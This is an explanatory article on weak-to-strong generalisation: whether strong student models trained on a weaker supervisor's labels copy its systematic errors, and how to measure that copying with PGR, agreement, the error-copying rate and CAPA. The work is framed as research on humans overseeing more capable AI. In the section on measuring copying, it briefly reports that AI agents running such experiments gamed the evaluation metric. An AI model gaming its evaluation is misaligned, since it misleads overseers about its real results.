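# Strong students that copy the systematic errors of weak supervisors

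## What it means for a student to copy its supervisor's errors

Weak-to-strong generalisation is when a student model learns from a less capable supervisor and ends up outperforming it. The supervisor provides the labels, which are the answers to the student's training examples, and some of them are wrong. The student can correct these mistakes or learn to make them itself.

Researchers are interested in this question because of a practical worry about supervising AI systems. Developers shape today's chatbots partly by having people compare or grade outputs, then training the chatbot to produce more of the kind they rate highly. That works as long as the raters can tell good outputs from bad ones. The OpenAI study *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a future assistant that writes a million lines of very complicated code, which no human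 could reliably check for safety or faithfulness to the user's instructions. Human labels on such code would be partly wrong. A system trained on them might give its own best judgement of the code, or it might predict what a human reviewer would say, including the reviewer's errors.

Nobody could test this directly in 2023, because no broadly superhuman model existed. Burns and colleagues therefore studied an analogous setup, with a small language model in place of the human reviewer and a much larger one in place of the superhuman system.

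### The experimental set-up

The models in these experiments have already gone through pretraining, the long first stage in which they learned to predict a very large body of text. Fine-tuning is a shorter second stage that trains a pretrained model further on examples of one task.

1. Researchers fine-tune a small pretrained model on ground truth, that is, on the correct labels. This model is the weak supervisor.
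2. The supervisor labels fresh examples from the same task. Its answers are the weak labels.
3. Researchers fine-tune a larger pretrained model, the strong student, on the weak labels.
4. They fine-tune another copy of the larger model on ground truth. The score of this copy is the strong ceiling, an estimate of how well the larger model could do the task with perfect supervision.

For their language tasks, Burns and colleagues split each dataset in half, trained the supervisor on one half and had it label the other. A model usually does better on examples it has trained on, so labels for the first half would have understated how often the supervisor errs. The tasks were 22 language datasets recast as two-way classification, a set of chess puzzles, and reward modelling (predicting which of several chatbot replies people prefer). All the models came from the GPT-4 family, and pretraining the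 largest took about ten million times as much computing power as pretraining the smallest. The experimenters withheld the ground-truth labels from the student and used them to score its performance.

Researchers still use this design. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) describes it as a standard tool for research on imperfect supervision. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) used it with two small open models, a supervisor with half a billion parameters and a student with four billion. It gave the same reason as OpenAI for using the design, which is that the weak model represents people and the strong model represents systems more capable than people.

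Training a strong model on a weaker model's labels is only an analogy for humans supervising more capable systems, and Burns and colleagues name two differences that may make copying look like a smaller problem in the laboratory than it would be in use. First, future systems will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say, because so much of their training text is human writing, so they may find human mistakes easy to imitate. The students in the 2023 experiments had no comparable practice in predicting a small language model's mistakes. Second, pretraining text probably contained questions much like the test questions, along with good human answers, so the students may have found the right answers unusually easy to reach.

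### Performance gap recovered

Burns and colleagues summarise each experiment in one number, the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

Suppose the supervisor answers 70% of the test questions correctly, the student 78%, and the ceiling model 87%. The student has gained 8 of a possible 17 points over its supervisor, so its PGR is 8/17, or about 0.47. The PGR would be 0 if the student only matched its supervisor, 1 if it reached the ceiling, and negative if it fell below 70%.

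When the supervisor's accuracy is close to the ceiling, PGR has a small denominator, so chance differences in the student's accuracy change it a lot. With the supervisor at 70% and the ceiling at 72%, one extra percentage point for the student raises PGR by 0.5. PGR also depends only on how many answers are right. The student at 78% may have kept most of its supervisor's mistakes and added none, or it may have dropped most of them and made new ones. Distinguishing these cases requires other measures, such as student-supervisor agreement and the error-copying rate.

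### Why the student's success is puzzling

A loss is a number that measures how far a model's answers are from its training labels, and training adjusts the model to lower it. In step 3 the labels come from the supervisor, so the loss is lowest when the student reproduces all of them, including the wrong ones. A student that also reproduced its supervisor's answers on new inputs would have the same accuracy as its supervisor, 70% in the example above, and a PGR of zero. Burns and colleagues expect that with infinite training data, simply fitting the weak labels would produce a perfect imitation of the supervisor.

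In the experiments, however, students beat their supervisors on nearly every task and at nearly every combination of model sizes. When GPT-4 learned language tasks from a supervisor at about the level of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, it typically recovered around half of the performance gap between the two models. In reward modelling, students usually recovered only about a tenth of the gap, but they still beat their supervisors.

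Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, ran the experiment on openly available models, with 12 pairings of supervisor and student and 15 of the same language tasks. On average the supervisors scored 79.2%, the trained students 82.5% and the ceiling models 86.3%, a PGR of about 0.46. Before this training the students had scored 75.1%, below the "weak" supervisors, which had already been fine-tuned, yet they still overtook them. The loss Goel and colleagues used also gives weight to the student's own confident answers, so this is not quite a test of pure imitation. The OpenAI figures above come from fitting the weak labels alone.

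Most explanations start from pretraining. Before a large language model meets its first weak label, it has already formed internal representations of grammar, sentiment, factual claims and much else. On this view, the labels add little to what it knows about the task itself. They mainly indicate which of its existing abilities is wanted, and they can do that even if some of them are wrong. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, go further and call pretraining an essential prerequisite. Earlier theoretical work had shown that learning fails from a random starting point. Yao and colleagues proved that a student can surpass its supervisor if pretraining first places it in a suitable region. In their analysis, the improvement then levels off at a point set by the supervisor's bias.

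Pretraining explains how a student could do better than its labels, but not why training on those labels doesn't bring it all the way down to their level. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Zeinalpour and Najafi, 2026) reviews the proposed explanations. Some rely on a difference in capacity between student and supervisor, others on constraints that keep the student from fitting the labels closely, and others on stopping training before the student has absorbed the supervisor's errors. The paper adds the number of weak labels as a factor, because a student that sees only a limited number may lack the information to reconstruct its supervisor exactly. All of these have some bearing on the OpenAI experiments, where the student language models trained for at most two epochs (complete passes through the training data) on modest datasets.

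### Memorised labels, learned error functions and hard inputs

A student and its supervisor can give the same wrong answer for different reasons. For example, the task might be to classify a product review as positive or negative.

Suppose the supervisor labels one positive review, "Arrived on Tuesday, works fine", as negative, and makes no similar mistake elsewhere. A large student that trains on the data many times can memorise this label. It then answers "negative" when given the same review again, but correctly answers "positive" for "Came on Monday, works well". Memorisation on a larger scale is called overfitting, where a model fits its training examples so closely that it does worse on new ones.

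Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, gives a precise definition. Train a model on a dataset S and find the probability that it reproduces the label y of example x. Then remove that single example, train again and find the probability once more:

mem = Pr[model trained on S answers y for x] − Pr[model trained on S without (x, y) answers y for x]

The label counts as memorised when the difference is large, for instance above 0.5. The model fits such a label even though the rest of the data gives little reason to predict it.

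Suppose instead that the supervisor reacts to words such as "bad" and "complaints" and ignores negation, so it marks "not bad at all" and "no complaints here" as negative. The weak labels then contain the same mistake hundreds of times. The pattern behind this mistake is the supervisor's error function, which determines which inputs the supervisor gets wrong and how. A student can learn this pattern like any other regularity. It will then mark "I have no complaints about the battery" as negative, even though that sentence isn't in its training data. Feldman's measure would be close to zero here, because the student would still learn the same rule if any one of the mislabelled reviews were removed.

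Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, distinguish the information a model contains about a specific dataset, which they call unintended memorisation, from the information it contains about the process that generated the data, which they call generalisation. In weak-to-strong training the supervisor is part of that process, so a learned error function counts as generalisation. The usual check for overfitting, testing the model on examples kept out of training, will not detect the error if those examples also carry weak labels. If the supervisor ignores negation, for example, a student that learns to do the same will appear to improve. Burns and colleagues accordingly expected that a student could overfit to its supervisor's errors within a single epoch, before it had trained on any example twice.

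A student and its supervisor can make the same mistake because the input is hard, even if the weak labels didn't cause the student's error. For example, a small model may well mistake the sarcastic complaint "Great, another charger that lasts a whole week" for praise, and a larger model may do the same even after training on ground-truth labels.

Shared mistakes of this kind are common among language models. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on a public leaderboard of multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models both answered incorrectly, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time on average, compared with the one third expected from random guessing among the wrong options. After adjusting for the models' accuracy, having the same developer was associated with an increase of only about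 two percentage points. These were not pairs of supervisor and student, so most of the overlap must have other causes, such as misleading questions or similar pretraining data. Copying is even harder to identify on yes-or-no questions, where two models that are both wrong must have given the same answer, so their agreement is no evidence of copying.

Comparing the student with the ceiling model partly helps to distinguish copied errors from errors on hard questions. Goel and colleagues sort their test questions by whether the supervisor and the ceiling model answer correctly. If both fail, the question may just be hard for models of this kind. If only the supervisor fails, the larger model can evidently answer the question, so a student that gets it wrong more plausibly learned the mistake from the weak labels.

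### Random and systematic errors

A student can learn to copy its supervisor's errors only if they follow a pattern in the input. Errors that do, like those on the negated reviews, are systematic. A random error is a wrong label that nothing in the input predicts, such as an annotator's misclick. Random errors tend to cancel out over many examples, while systematic errors reinforce each other.

Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, produced both kinds of error on purpose. They trained a small model on tasks such as sending a message to the right department, after replacing a share of the correct labels with wrong ones. In the random version, the replacement was any of the other options, chosen with equal probability. In the patterned version, the replacement for a given correct label was always the same wrong option, the one that well-trained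 models were most likely to confuse with it. They argue that the patterned version is harder to learn from because the wrong labels agree with each other. But chance still decided which messages received a wrong label, and only the choice of wrong label was predictable. A real weak supervisor's mistakes have more structure, since the input affects both whether the supervisor errs and what it answers instead.

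A trained model that always gives the same answer to the same input makes no random errors. Its mistakes follow some rule, however complicated, and a student's ability to copy them depends on whether it can find that rule from the labels it has. A rule such as "ignore the word *not*" is easy to find. If the rule depends on thousands of small peculiarities in the supervisor's weights, the student may be unable to find it, and the resulting errors are then effectively random for that student. A larger student, or the same one with more labels, might still learn them.

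## Measuring how much a student copies

PGR is still the usual headline score for weak-to-strong experiments, but it doesn't measure how many of the supervisor's mistakes the student repeats. To measure that, researchers have to compare the student's answers with the supervisor's, question by question. In 2026 Anthropic used PGR to score AI agents that ran weak-to-strong experiments on their own, and the agents sometimes gamed the evaluation in ways Anthropic hadn't anticipated. The company concluded that the bottleneck in alignment research is shifting from proposing and testing ideas to designing good metrics.

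### Agreement and the error-copying rate

Agreement is the share of test inputs on which the student and the supervisor give the same answer. Because it combines desirable matches on the supervisor's correct answers with undesirable matches on its mistakes, researchers split it into two measures. Agreement where the supervisor is right is the share of the supervisor's correct answers that the student also gives. The error-copying rate is the share of the supervisor's mistakes that the student repeats.

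Suppose a test has 1,000 questions with two possible answers each, and the supervisor is right on 700 of them. The student gets 640 of those 700 right, and 140 of the 300 the supervisor gets wrong.

| | Supervisor right | Supervisor wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student right | 640 | 140 | 780 |
| Student wrong | 60 | 160 | 220 |
| Total | 700 | 300 | 1,000 |

The student is 78% accurate. It gives the supervisor's answer on 800 of the 1,000 questions, so agreement is 80%. It agrees on 640 of the 700 questions the supervisor gets right, or 91%, and on 160 of the 300 the supervisor gets wrong, so the error-copying rate is 53%.

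Each question has only two possible answers, so on the 300 questions that the supervisor gets wrong, any wrong answer from the student matches the supervisor's. The copying rate of 53% is therefore the student's error rate on those questions. A model that had never seen a weak label could also have a high copying rate if the questions were hard.

This also ties the measures together. On two-answer tasks, agreement and accuracy can differ only because of the questions that the supervisor gets wrong:

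agreement − student accuracy = (1 − supervisor accuracy) × (2 × copying rate − 1)

In the example, both sides equal 0.02. The two accuracies and the agreement are enough to calculate the copying rate without the individual answers. Agreement is higher than the student's accuracy exactly when the student repeats more than half of its supervisor's mistakes.

Copying is easier to measure on tasks with many possible answers. In a chess puzzle, a student can miss the best move and still choose a different wrong move from its supervisor. When this happens, the copying rate is lower than the student's error rate on the same puzzles. Matching wrong moves still don't prove copying. Kim and colleagues found that models often choose the same wrong answer even when neither supervised the other.

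Burns and colleagues measured agreement for students they trained simply to fit the weak labels. Agreement was high in language tasks, chess and reward modelling at all model sizes, and it was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's own accuracy. If a student matched its supervisor only on correct answers, agreement could not exceed the supervisor's accuracy, so the excess gives a minimum number of shared mistakes. In the example above, the student agrees on 800 questions with a supervisor that is right on 700, so they share at least 100 mistakes. The actual number is 160, because the student also rejects 60 of the supervisor's correct answers.

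Burns and colleagues took the high agreement as a sign that students were imitating some of the supervisor's errors. They also tried a confidence loss, which rewards the student for confident answers even when they contradict the weak labels. Agreement fell, mainly because the student repeated fewer of its supervisor's mistakes. In a few of the most successful cases, agreement dropped below the student's accuracy, which on a two-answer task means that the student repeated fewer than half of the supervisor's mistakes.

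### Shared difficulty and the ground-truth-trained control

Readers disagreed about how much copying OpenAI's figures showed, including in the comments on *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players*, a 2024 fictional dialogue about whether training can give AI systems the goals their developers intend. One commenter estimated from OpenAI's graphs that, on the language tasks, the supervisor was right about 60% of the time, and the student matched about 90% of the supervisor's correct answers and 70% of its wrong ones. By this estimate, the student was wrong on 34% of all questions (6% where the supervisor was right and 28% where both were wrong). The commenter attributed the whole 28% to the student learning the supervisor's errors, and called this the main thing holding the student back.

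Another commenter objected that this would be correct only if the student would have answered all of those questions correctly without the weak labels. There was no reason to expect that, because some questions are hard for both models, and the models are similar enough to share some quirks. For instance, if the student and supervisor are about the same size, a student trained on ground truth would be nearly identical to the supervisor, so it would make nearly the same mistakes without copying them.

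The objection also applies to comparisons between students. In OpenAI's graphs, larger students repeat fewer of the supervisor's mistakes, but larger models also make fewer mistakes of their own. The agreement graphs don't include students of the same size trained on ground truth, so they can't show whether larger students copy less. The objector did not dismiss the worry about copying altogether, but thought the stronger evidence for it came from OpenAI's additional tests with artificial errors that were easy to predict, where the students overfitted heavily.

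The ceiling model from the standard experiment, which is trained on ground truth, can serve as the missing control. Researchers only need to record its answers to the questions the supervisor gets wrong.

In the 1,000-question example, suppose the control is wrong on 90 of those 300 questions. Its "copying rate" is 30%, although it never saw a weak label. The student's rate was 53%, so the weak labels might account for the excess of 23 percentage points, or 70 questions. The student's other 90 repeated mistakes are no more than we would expect from a similar model that had not seen the weak labels.

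Sometimes only the control's overall accuracy is known. Suppose it is 87%, which means 130 wrong answers. Even if all 130 were among the supervisor's 300 mistakes, the control's rate would be 43%, so the student's excess would still be at least 10 points. Such a bound is useful for older papers that report accuracies and agreement but no breakdown by question.

Subtracting one rate from the other gives only a net figure. The student may have answered some of the control's 90 failures correctly and picked up more than 70 other mistakes from the labels. To find out, researchers have to sort the questions individually, as Goel and colleagues did. They trained the control on the same half of the data as the supervisor, so neither model had seen the half with weak labels, and they could make the same comparison on the student's training inputs and on new test inputs. The table gives the student's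 average accuracy in each group of questions, over 12 pairs of models and 15 two-answer tasks.

| Supervisor | Control | Student right on test inputs | Student right on training inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 97% | 98% |
| Wrong | Right | 72% | 56% |
| Right | Wrong | 42% | 59% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 12% | 9% |

The clearest evidence of copying is in the group where only the supervisor is wrong. The student repeats the supervisor's mistake there on 28% of the test inputs. The rate ranges from 23% to 32% across the 12 pairs of models.

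Some of this would probably happen without weak labels. Goel and colleagues found that when they retrained models on a different random half of the correctly labelled data, about 10 or 11% of the predictions changed. A second control would therefore fail some questions that the first one answered correctly. Predictions are likely to change more often on questions where models disagree than on easy ones, so subtracting 11 points from the 28% may not be enough. A better baseline would be a second control's error rate on these questions.

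The figures also support the objection about shared difficulty. Together with the overall accuracies, they imply that the supervisors were wrong on about 21% of the test questions. The raw copying rate on those questions was around 60%, while the control got 52% of them wrong. Roughly three quarters of the repeated mistakes were on questions that the control also got wrong. These estimates are rough because averages over tasks and model pairs hide differences in the size of each group.

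Two features of the experiment may have kept the excess small. Goel and colleagues used the confidence loss, which reduced copying in the OpenAI experiments. Their control was also only about seven points more accurate than the supervisor on average. If the gap were larger, the control would miss fewer of the questions that the supervisor misses, and shared difficulty could explain less of the overlap.

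Following the supervisor can also help. Where the supervisor was right and the control wrong, the student was right 42% of the time, far more often than where both were wrong. Goel and colleagues call this the transfer of complementary knowledge, which is knowledge the smaller model has and the larger one lacks. A student that was right whenever either the supervisor or the control was right would have scored 89.2%, compared with 86.3% for the control alone. The strong ceiling is therefore not a true upper limit, and a student that copied nothing would lose the correct answers it gains from the supervisor.

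### Adjusting for accuracy with CAPA

Agreement also rises as models become more accurate, whether or not their mistakes are related. If two models are each right on 90% of two-answer questions and their errors are independent, they will agree on 82% of the questions, with both right on 81% and both wrong on 1%. Two such models at 50% accuracy would agree on half. Comparing raw agreement between pairs with different accuracies is therefore misleading.

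Goel and colleagues correct for this with a score they call Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement, or CAPA:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The observed agreement is how often the two models would agree if each picked its answers at random according to the probabilities it assigns to the options. It is calculated by multiplying the two models' probabilities for each option, adding up the products for each question, and averaging these sums over all questions.

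The expected agreement is what two models of the same accuracy would reach if their errors were independent. Let p₁ and p₂ be the average probabilities that the two models assign to the correct option, and let k be the number of options:

expected agreement = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) / (k − 1)

The first part is the chance that both are right. The second is the chance that both are wrong and pick the same wrong option, assuming that wrong answers are spread evenly over the k − 1 wrong options. If the number of options varies between questions, the formula uses the average of 1/(k − 1).

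A CAPA of 0 means the models agree as often as independent models with the same accuracies would. Positive values, up to a maximum of 1, mean they agree more often, and negative values mean they agree less often. If each question has two options and CAPA uses only the models' chosen answers, it equals an older measure called error consistency. With more options, the two measures differ because error consistency counts any two wrong answers as a match, even if they are different.

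Probabilities contain information that chosen answers don't. For example, two models that assign 51% and 49% to the first of two options choose opposite answers, although they barely disagree. One drawback of CAPA for studying copying is that a student that exactly reproduces its supervisor's probabilities scores 1 only if the supervisor is completely certain of every answer.

In the 1,000-question example, using chosen answers only, the expected agreement between student and supervisor is 0.78 × 0.70 + 0.22 × 0.30 = 0.612. The observed agreement is 0.80, so CAPA is 0.188/0.388, or about 0.48. The control with 87% accuracy agrees with the supervisor on 750 questions, 660 where both are right and 90 where both are wrong, which gives a CAPA of about 0.29. The control has copied nothing, but its CAPA is well above zero because some questions are hard for both models. CAPA adjusts for accuracy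 but not for shared difficulty, so a high value can't be attributed to the weak labels without a control.

Goel and colleagues mostly used CAPA to compare models before weak-to-strong training. They paired four supervisors of about one to three billion parameters with three students of seven to nine billion. For each pair and each of the 15 tasks, they measured how similar the supervisor was to the student before training, then how much the student's accuracy rose after training on the supervisor's labels. They measured this gain from the student's starting accuracy, whereas PGR measures the gain over the supervisor's accuracy.

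Students gained more on tasks where their mistakes had less in common with the supervisor's. The correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85. The difference in accuracy between the two models accounted for much of this, and when Goel and colleagues controlled for it, the correlation shrank to −0.35 but remained statistically significant. Their explanation is that a student can learn more from a supervisor that errs on different questions, because the supervisor's labels are often right where the student would have been wrong.

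Similarity depended mostly on the task and varied little between pairs of models on the same task, so the 180 training runs provide less evidence than 180 independent runs would. Goel and colleagues also dropped three other supervisors from the analysis because students sometimes lost accuracy after training on those supervisors' labels, so the finding applies to supervisors that were good enough to be useful. The finding is also a correlation, as they acknowledge. To establish a cause, they would need a way to make one model less similar to another without making it less capable.

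They then tested whether more capable models make more similar mistakes. They sorted 130 language models from a public leaderboard into five groups by accuracy and calculated each model's average CAPA with models from other developers in the same group. Similarity rose with capability on both multiple-choice test sets. It was nearly the same for easy and hard questions, with a slight rise for the hardest, so question difficulty does not seem to explain the trend. The trend was stronger among models fine-tuned to follow requests (instruction tuning), perhaps because developers use similar data for this tuning.

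These models were not supervisors and students, so the trend doesn't show that more capable students copy more. It does make a control more important, because if capable models increasingly make the same mistakes anyway, a growing share of the overlap between a student's errors and its supervisor's will not come from the weak labels.

### Fit to wrong labels in the training set

Copying on test inputs shows what the student has learned to do in general. To find out whether it has also memorised individual labels, researchers can take the training examples whose weak labels are wrong and score the student's answers against both the wrong labels and the corrected ones. The two scores add up to 100% if there are only two possible answers, but with more than two, the student may give an answer that matches neither label.

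The student's overall accuracy on its training labels doesn't show how many of the wrong labels it has copied. If 30% of the labels are wrong, a student that fits 70% of all the labels might have fitted every correct label and none of the wrong ones, which would be ideal, or it might have fitted 70% of each kind.

In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Track Memorization*, Forouzesh, Sedghi and Thiran (2022) measured how well image classifiers fitted correct labels separately from how well they fitted wrong ones. They trained many networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with 50% label noise. Networks did better on new images if they fitted more of the correct labels, and worse if they fitted more of the wrong ones. They call the fit to wrong labels memorisation, which is accurate for random labels because the network has no pattern to learn them from.

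A student trained on weak labels can memorise the supervisor's errors or learn errors that carry over to new inputs, and comparing training inputs with new inputs helps to separate the two. In experiments by Goel and colleagues, on inputs that only the supervisor got wrong, the student gave the supervisor's answer 44% of the time in the training set and 28% of the time in the test set. The two sets are comparable because neither the supervisor nor the control had trained on either. The difference of 16 points depends on the student having seen those labels. The 28% on test inputs includes both learned errors and ordinary variation between training runs.

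### Measures that work without ground truth

Most of these measures require the correct answers. To calculate the error-copying rate, researchers must know which of the supervisor's answers are wrong, and they also need enough correct labels to train a control model. People supervising a system more capable than themselves may not have these labels.

Measuring agreement requires only the supervisor's answers on new inputs, alongside the student's. Burns and colleagues used agreement with held-out weak labels to decide when to stop training on the language tasks. But whether a given level of agreement is good or bad depends on the supervisor's accuracy. If the supervisor is right 70% of the time, a perfect student will agree with it on 70% of two-answer questions, and higher agreement means the student shares some of the supervisor's errors. If the supervisor is right 90% of the time, agreement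 of 80% means the student is rejecting some correct answers.

A small sample with correct answers gives estimates of both models' accuracy. On two-answer tasks, the copying rate can be calculated from these estimates and how often the two models agree. CAPA can use the same sample, since it needs correct answers only for the expected agreement, which depends on each model's average probability for the correct option. Small samples give imprecise results. If experts check 200 questions and the supervisor is wrong on 30% of them, there will be about 60 mistakes. A copying rate of 53% measured directly on 60 mistakes has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points.

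Another option is to have a language model judge the student's answers. Goel and colleagues tested this with 9 judges and 39 other models. The judges marked free-text answers as right or wrong without seeing the correct answer, and they gave higher marks to models whose mistakes were similar to their own. The average correlation between similarity and marks was 0.84. When they controlled for the accuracy of the judged models, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge.

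In one case, the judge Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, as correct, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On the multiple-choice version of the questions, the Llama model scored higher, 51% to 41%. A judge that makes the same mistakes as the supervisor would likewise tend to mark them correct when the student repeats them, so copying would look rarer than it is.

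Memorisation is easier to track without ground truth. Forouzesh and colleagues do it by testing how readily a network takes in labels that are certain to be meaningless. At each stage of training, they take a small batch of inputs, give them random labels and calculate the network's loss on them. They then make one training update on a copy of the network, using only this batch, and calculate the loss again. The main training run continues unaffected. The average drop in loss up to that point is the network's susceptibility:

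susceptibility = average of (loss on random labels before the update − loss after it)

The idea came from observing how long different networks take to learn a wrong label. Forouzesh and colleagues took a network that was 95% accurate on new images and trained it on a single picture of a deer labeled "cat". It took 99 steps to learn the label. Another network of the same design had trained on data with 50% label noise and was only 58% accurate. It learned the label in two steps.

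Across a range of networks trained on CIFAR-10 with 50% label noise, susceptibility had a correlation of 0.88 with how well a network fit the wrong labels. It also helped in choosing between networks. Those with low susceptibility and a good overall fit to the training labels averaged 76% accuracy on new images, compared with 78% when Forouzesh and colleagues chose networks using the correct labels.

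Susceptibility measures how easily a network absorbs random labels, which is only part of the problem in weak-to-strong training. A student that has learned to ignore negation in product reviews might resist random labels well and still mark "no complaints here" as negative every time.

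## Random errors average out and systematic errors are learned

### Why random errors average out

Suppose a faulty process flips 30% of the labels on a set of product reviews at random. Each label then has a 70% chance of being right. If the student sees 25 similar reviews, all of them actually positive, and follows the majority of their labels, it will be right about 98% of the time, because the majority is wrong only if the process flips at least 13 of the 25. With five similar reviews, it would be right 84% of the time.

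The argument also covers ambiguous reviews. Let p be the probability that a review like this one is really positive, and let r be the flip rate. A review gets a positive label if it is positive and its label survives, or if it is negative and its label flips:

share of positive labels = p(1 − r) + (1 − p)r

Subtracting one half from both sides and rearranging gives:

share of positive labels − 1/2 = (1 − 2r)(p − 1/2)

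If r is below one half, then 1 − 2r is positive, and most of the labels are positive exactly when p is above one half. The best prediction is therefore the same as with correct labels. *Label Noise* (2024) calls this property immunity, because a learner can ignore the noise and still learn the best classifier. At a flip rate of one half the labels contain no information, and above it the best prediction reverses.

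With more than two options, training can tolerate more label errors if they are spread evenly across the wrong options. For example, if 60% of the labels are wrong and there are four options, the correct option still gets 40% of the labels and each of the others gets 20%.

Random flips do weaken the signal. With 30% flips, clearly positive reviews get positive labels 70% of the time instead of 100%, so the student needs more examples to distinguish that rate from 50%. By the formula in *From Theory to Decision Rule* (Xu, James and Ryu, 2026), a label with a 30% chance of being flipped is worth about 0.12 of a correct label on a balanced two-way task, so eight or nine of them replace one correct label. At a flip rate of 45%, it takes about 140. As long as the errors are independent, though, adding more noisy labels never makes the student worse.

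In practice a student rarely sees 25 versions of the same review, but it averages over similar inputs because it has to fit them all with the same parameters. A student that memorises each label separately doesn't average at all. Averaging can also fail if the student is too simple. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) cites a 2008 result by Long and Servedio that some common training losses can leave a linear classifier no better than guessing, even when the noise is uniform.

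### Why systematic errors are learned

Now suppose the labels come from a supervisor that ignores negation. If the 25 similar reviews all resemble "no complaints here", all 25 labels are wrong, and so is the majority label. More reviews of the same kind would only add more wrong labels.

The training loss is lowest for a student that matches every weak label, right or wrong. The usual loss for classification is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the student gives to the label. Suppose 30% of the labels are wrong, and the student can work out every correct answer but can't identify the wrong labels. It minimizes its loss by giving each correct answer a probability of 70%, for an average loss of about 0.61. No rule can do better on new examples if the errors are random, but if they follow a pattern, a student that learns the pattern can lower its loss to zero. Training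 therefore pushes the student to learn the pattern in the supervisor's errors, whereas random errors can only be memorized one training example at a time.

With only a few labels, many different functions fit the data, and some of them are more accurate than the supervisor. Each further label rules out some of the functions that differ from the supervisor's. Xu and colleagues describe the effect with a formula for the student's test error, where n₁ is the number of correct labels and n₂ the number of weak labels:

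test error = α/(n₁ + λn₂)^β + δ/(1 + γn₁)^ρ + ε

The first term is the error caused by too little data. Both kinds of label reduce it, and λ sets how much a label of one kind counts relative to a label of the other. The second term is the error that the student copies from the supervisor, and only correct labels reduce it. The last term, ε, is the error that even a perfect classifier would make. The remaining letters are constants that depend on the task and the models.

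If the student has only weak labels, n₁ is zero. As n₂ grows, the first term disappears and the error approaches δ + ε, which is the supervisor's own error. This assumes that the student can represent the supervisor's function and that training finds it. The derivation also treats the student as approximately linear in its parameters, which real networks may not be.

### From uniform to input-dependent noise

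Most annotation errors fall between uniformly random and perfectly predictable. The survey *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (2020) classifies label noise by which factors affect the probability of a wrong label.

| Type of noise | The chance of an error depends on | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform, or symmetric | Nothing | 30% of all reviews get the wrong label |
| Class-dependent | The correct label | 60% of positive reviews and 10% of negative ones get the wrong label |
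| Input-dependent, or instance-dependent | The input and the correct label | Positive reviews that contain a negation get the wrong label |

For class-dependent noise, let a be the share of positive reviews with a negative label, and b the share of negative reviews with a positive label. Then:

share of positive labels = b + (1 − a − b)p

If a and b add up to less than 1, reviews that are more likely to be positive still get positive labels more often, but the majority label can be wrong. In the table's example, clearly positive reviews get positive labels 40% of the time and clearly negative ones 10% of the time. A student that follows the majority would call every review negative, although a cutoff of 25% would separate the two groups perfectly.

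Choosing that cutoff requires some knowledge of the error rates. *Bayes classifier cannot be learned from noisy responses with unknown noise rates* (2023) proves that without this knowledge, unlimited noisy data may not be enough to identify the best classifier, even when the true proportions of the classes are known. The exception is a task with two equally common classes.

Khan and Misri created patterned, class-dependent errors by giving each correct label one fixed wrong replacement. They trained on 2,818 examples. With 20% of the labels wrong, patterned errors lowered accuracy by 7.4 percentage points and uniform errors lowered it by 3.4. Uniform errors did similar damage only at 40%, where accuracy fell by 8.7 points, and they had no detectable effect at 10%.

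In both versions 80% of the labels were correct, so the majority label would have been right on any clear-cut message. The losses suggest that the model had too few examples to average out the errors completely, especially where two options were easy to confuse. Khan and Misri ran each noisy condition only once and used the test questions to work out which options were easy to confuse. They acknowledge that this could exaggerate the difference.

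With input-dependent noise, the flip rate r varies between inputs. The more likely label is the correct one where r is below one half and the wrong one where r is above it. The average error rate is therefore a poor guide to how much a student can recover. With enough data, a student can recover all the correct answers from a labeller that has a 30% chance of error on every review, but if the labeller is always wrong on 30% of the reviews and always right on the rest, the student cannot identify the mistakes from the labels alone.

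Errors that depend on the input can still average out. If people misread sarcastic reviews 45% of the time and other reviews 10% of the time, most labels in both groups are right. Sarcasm becomes a systematic problem only when people misread it more than half the time.

Some theoretical guarantees for input-dependent noise don't cover the kind of supervisor used in weak-to-strong experiments. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) requires the error rates for positive and negative cases to add up to less than 1 at every input. A trained model that always gives the same answer to the same input can't meet this condition. If it calls a review negative, its error rate on that review is 1 if the review is really positive and 0 if it is really negative, so the two rates add up to 1.

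A student may still correct such a supervisor if the wrong labels are scattered among correctly labelled inputs that are similar in the features the student uses. This depends on how the supervisor's errors correlate with those features.

### OpenAI's tests with artificial errors

Burns and colleagues tested the effect of error structure directly, by changing which labels were wrong while keeping the number of errors the same.

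The simplest test used linear probes, which are small classifiers that take a weighted sum of a larger model's internal features. The features came from a mid-sized model in the GPT-4 family as it processed SciQ, a dataset of science questions. The weak supervisor was a probe that could use only some of the features, and the student was a probe that could use those and others. The student could therefore reproduce the supervisor exactly by giving the extra features no weight. The supervisor trained on 10,000 examples and then labelled another 13,000 for the student.

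Students barely improved on their supervisors. On test questions they agreed with the supervisor much more often than the supervisor was right, so they had learned many of its mistakes. Agreement was still below 100%, which Burns and colleagues attribute to the limited number of examples and a mild penalty on large weights.

They then replaced the supervisor's labels with correct ones and flipped some at random to match the supervisor's accuracy. Students trained on these labels were far more accurate than the labels.

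In a third version, Burns and colleagues combined the two kinds of error by randomly flipping some of the labels from a supervisor with 300 features. Students that could use all the features averaged out the random flips but learned the systematic errors, so they ended up about as accurate as the original 300-feature supervisor.

This also suggests that adding random noise to weak labels won't remove a supervisor's systematic errors. Burns and colleagues added such noise in their main experiments. It made the supervisor harder for students to imitate, especially early in training, but didn't improve the students' final performance.

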